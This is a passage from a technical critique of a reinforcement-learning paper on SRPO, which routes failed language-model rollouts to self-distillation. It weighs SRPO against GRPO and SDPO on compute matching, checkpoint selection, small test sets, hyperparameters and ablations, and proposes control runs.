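Gengsheng Li and colleagues based this design on a diagnostic with Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions. They applied SDPO only to failed rollouts in one run and only to correct rollouts in another. The first run kept most of SDPO's benefit, while the second got worse and became unstable. They argue that a correct rollout has no mistake to fix, so training it to resemble another correct rollout only imposes arbitrary preferences. The runs are good evidence that SDPO suits failures better than successes, at least on this benchmark. But they don't test whether SDPO is better than GRPO for the failures, or whether GRPO adds anything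 on the successes.

### SRPO's scores over ten hours

The team compared SRPO with GRPO and SDPO on four sets of science questions and one test of tool use. The GRPO baseline includes several recent improvements, such as a higher upper clipping limit and a correction for differences between the generation and training software. The budget was time on the same eight GPUs. These are the averages over the five benchmarks:

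| Model | Method | 1 hour | 5 hours | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 61.8 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | SDPO | 64.8 | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | SRPO | 66.9 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 61.8 | 68.4 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | SDPO | 65.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | SRPO | 65.8 | 71.2 | 74.2 |

Matching hours and reporting three budgets are strengths, but the comparison would look different if it were matched by rollouts. Averaged over ten hours, a step took 75.8 seconds with SRPO and 91.5 with GRPO, partly because SRPO's answers were shorter. SRPO therefore completed about 475 steps, or roughly 122,000 rollouts, while GRPO completed about 393 steps, or roughly 101,000 rollouts. This advantage can count toward a claim about saving time, but not toward one about learning more from each rollout.

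Each entry in the table is the highest score the run had reached within the budget. The benchmarks have only training and test questions, so the team effectively picked each checkpoint by its test score. Under this rule, a score can never fall as the budget grows, which favors SDPO. Its average is the same at 5 and 10 hours because its best checkpoints came before the fifth hour, although the training curves show it getting much worse later on some benchmarks. The rule's effect on the gap between SRPO and GRPO is unknown, but reporting the final checkpoint's scores as well would show it.

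The test sets are small, with 210 questions in chemistry and only 50 in biology. On Qwen3-8B, SRPO leads GRPO by 2.2 points in biology, which is about one question. On Qwen3-4B, biology accounts for almost half of SRPO's overall lead, which falls from 4.4 to 3.0 points without it.

The paper reports no repeated seeds. The shaded bands on its curves accompany averages over five training steps, so they probably show fluctuation within a run. The original SDPO paper, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, provides a rough idea of how much repeated experiments can differ. It used the same benchmarks, data splits and settings. For the untrained Qwen3-8B, the two papers agree to within half a point on every benchmark, so the evaluations match well. After five hours of training, they disagree about which method is better:

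| Source | GRPO | SDPO | SDPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SDPO paper | 70.4 | 72.0 | +1.7 |
| SRPO paper | 72.5 | 71.1 | −1.4 |

The lead changed by 3.1 points, almost as much as SRPO's 3.4-point lead over GRPO at ten hours. Different hardware may account for some of the change, because the original team used four GPUs of another type, so five hours would not have allowed the same number of steps. But in biology alone, GRPO's score rose by 8.2 points, or about four questions.

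### SRPO's settings

The three methods also ran with different settings:

| Setting | GRPO | SDPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Questions per update | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| Updates per batch of 32 questions | 4 | 1 | 1 |

It makes sense to tune each method separately, because identical settings can put one at a disadvantage. In the original SDPO paper, GRPO averaged 63.3% after five hours with SDPO's batch settings, 7.1 points less than with its own. The SRPO paper used the settings found by grid search in the SDPO paper.

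However, that search chose the settings with the best accuracy at five hours on different hardware, while the SRPO paper draws its main conclusion from results at ten hours. SDPO learned fast and then deteriorated, as one might expect if its learning rate was too high for a long run. SRPO used half that rate, so some of the stability that the paper attributes to routing may come from the smaller updates. The paper doesn't include a run of SDPO at SRPO's rate.

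### What SRPO's ablations leave out

The ablations test two parts of the method on Qwen3-8B. The scores are again five-benchmark averages.

| Arm | 1 hour | 5 hours | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SRPO | 66.9 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| SRPO without the token weights | 66.5 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| Both signals on every rollout, fixed weights | 67.2 | 72.3 | 72.3 |

SRPO leads GRPO by 1.6 points at ten hours without the token weights, and the weights add another 1.8. More than half of the full method's 3.4-point lead therefore depends on the weights, which are separate from the routing rule. The team deserves credit for measuring the two separately, but they did not test the weights in ordinary SDPO, so it's unclear whether the weights need routing to work.

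The last arm is a joint loss with 90% of the weight on GRPO's advantages and 10% on SDPO's. It scores 3.3 points lower than routing at ten hours. But the team tried only this weight, which they took from the SDPO paper, which used it for programming problems. The joint loss also applies SDPO to correct rollouts, which the team's own diagnostic had shown to be harmful. It never reduces SDPO's influence, whereas SRPO uses less self-distillation as more rollouts succeed. A tuned weight that declined over the run would be a harder test.

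The paper supports the pipeline claim reasonably well for these benchmarks. However, it has no arm that assigns rollouts at random and none with fixed proportions, so its results can't separate the value of routing by correctness from the value of gradually withdrawing self-distillation.

Later papers that retested SRPO don't settle this either. In *H²SD*, SRPO did worse than GRPO overall and trailed it by 3.4 and 2.7 points on mathematics alone. But that version of SRPO gave the teacher hints written by a stronger model instead of the student's own successful rollouts, so it wasn't quite the same method. *I-SDPO* argues against routing individual rollouts at all. If one rollout in 16 is right, SRPO takes the 15 failures away from GRPO, which then loses the contrast between success and failure that it learns from. I-SDPO keeps such groups intact and reports higher scores than SRPO on all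 four science subjects. However, its runs lasted only two passes over the data, and its GRPO baseline averaged 56.7% on those subjects, compared with 75.2% after ten hours in the SRPO paper's runs with Qwen3-8B. The ranking may not hold in longer training.

### The next runs for SRPO

Training SDPO on the chemistry questions at SRPO's learning rate would require no new code and take ten hours on eight GPUs. If SDPO no longer deteriorates, the learning rate explains at least part of SRPO's stability.

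To test the routing rule, the team could add a matched shuffle on the same benchmark, which has the most test questions. It would permute the assignments among each question's rollouts. This works whenever at least two rollouts are correct, because each rollout then has a correct one other than itself to show the teacher. If two of eight are correct, SRPO sends the six failures to SDPO, while the shuffle sends six at random, including 1.5 correct ones on average. If only one is correct, it can't serve as its own example, so the code should leave that group's assignments unchanged. Three seeds for each arm, both without the token weights, would take 480 GPU-hours.

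This kind of control is practical. *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies video-generation models, includes an arm that permutes the router's scores among the candidate blocks and still keeps half of those blocks.

### Both papers against the controls

| Control | Self-Routing | SRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scores agree with an outside source | Absent: MATH-500 scores are far below the official ones | Met: within half a point of the SDPO paper |
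| Tuned single-recipe baselines | Not reported: no learning rates or account of tuning | Partly met: tuned for five hours, judged at ten |
| SFT followed by RL | Absent | Absent |
| Same training questions in every arm | Met | Met |
| Matched compute | Partly met: estimated but not equalised | Met in hours, but not in rollouts |
| Fixed mixture or joint loss | Partly met: one random mixture | Partly met: a joint loss with one weight |
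| Replayed schedule | Absent | Absent |
| Matched shuffle | Partly met: for the accuracy-based rule only | Absent |
| One-signal rule | Met: accuracy alone | Met: correctness is the router's only signal |
| Repeated seeds and intervals | Not reported | Not reported |
| Checkpoints chosen without test scores | Not reported | Absent: best test score within each budget |
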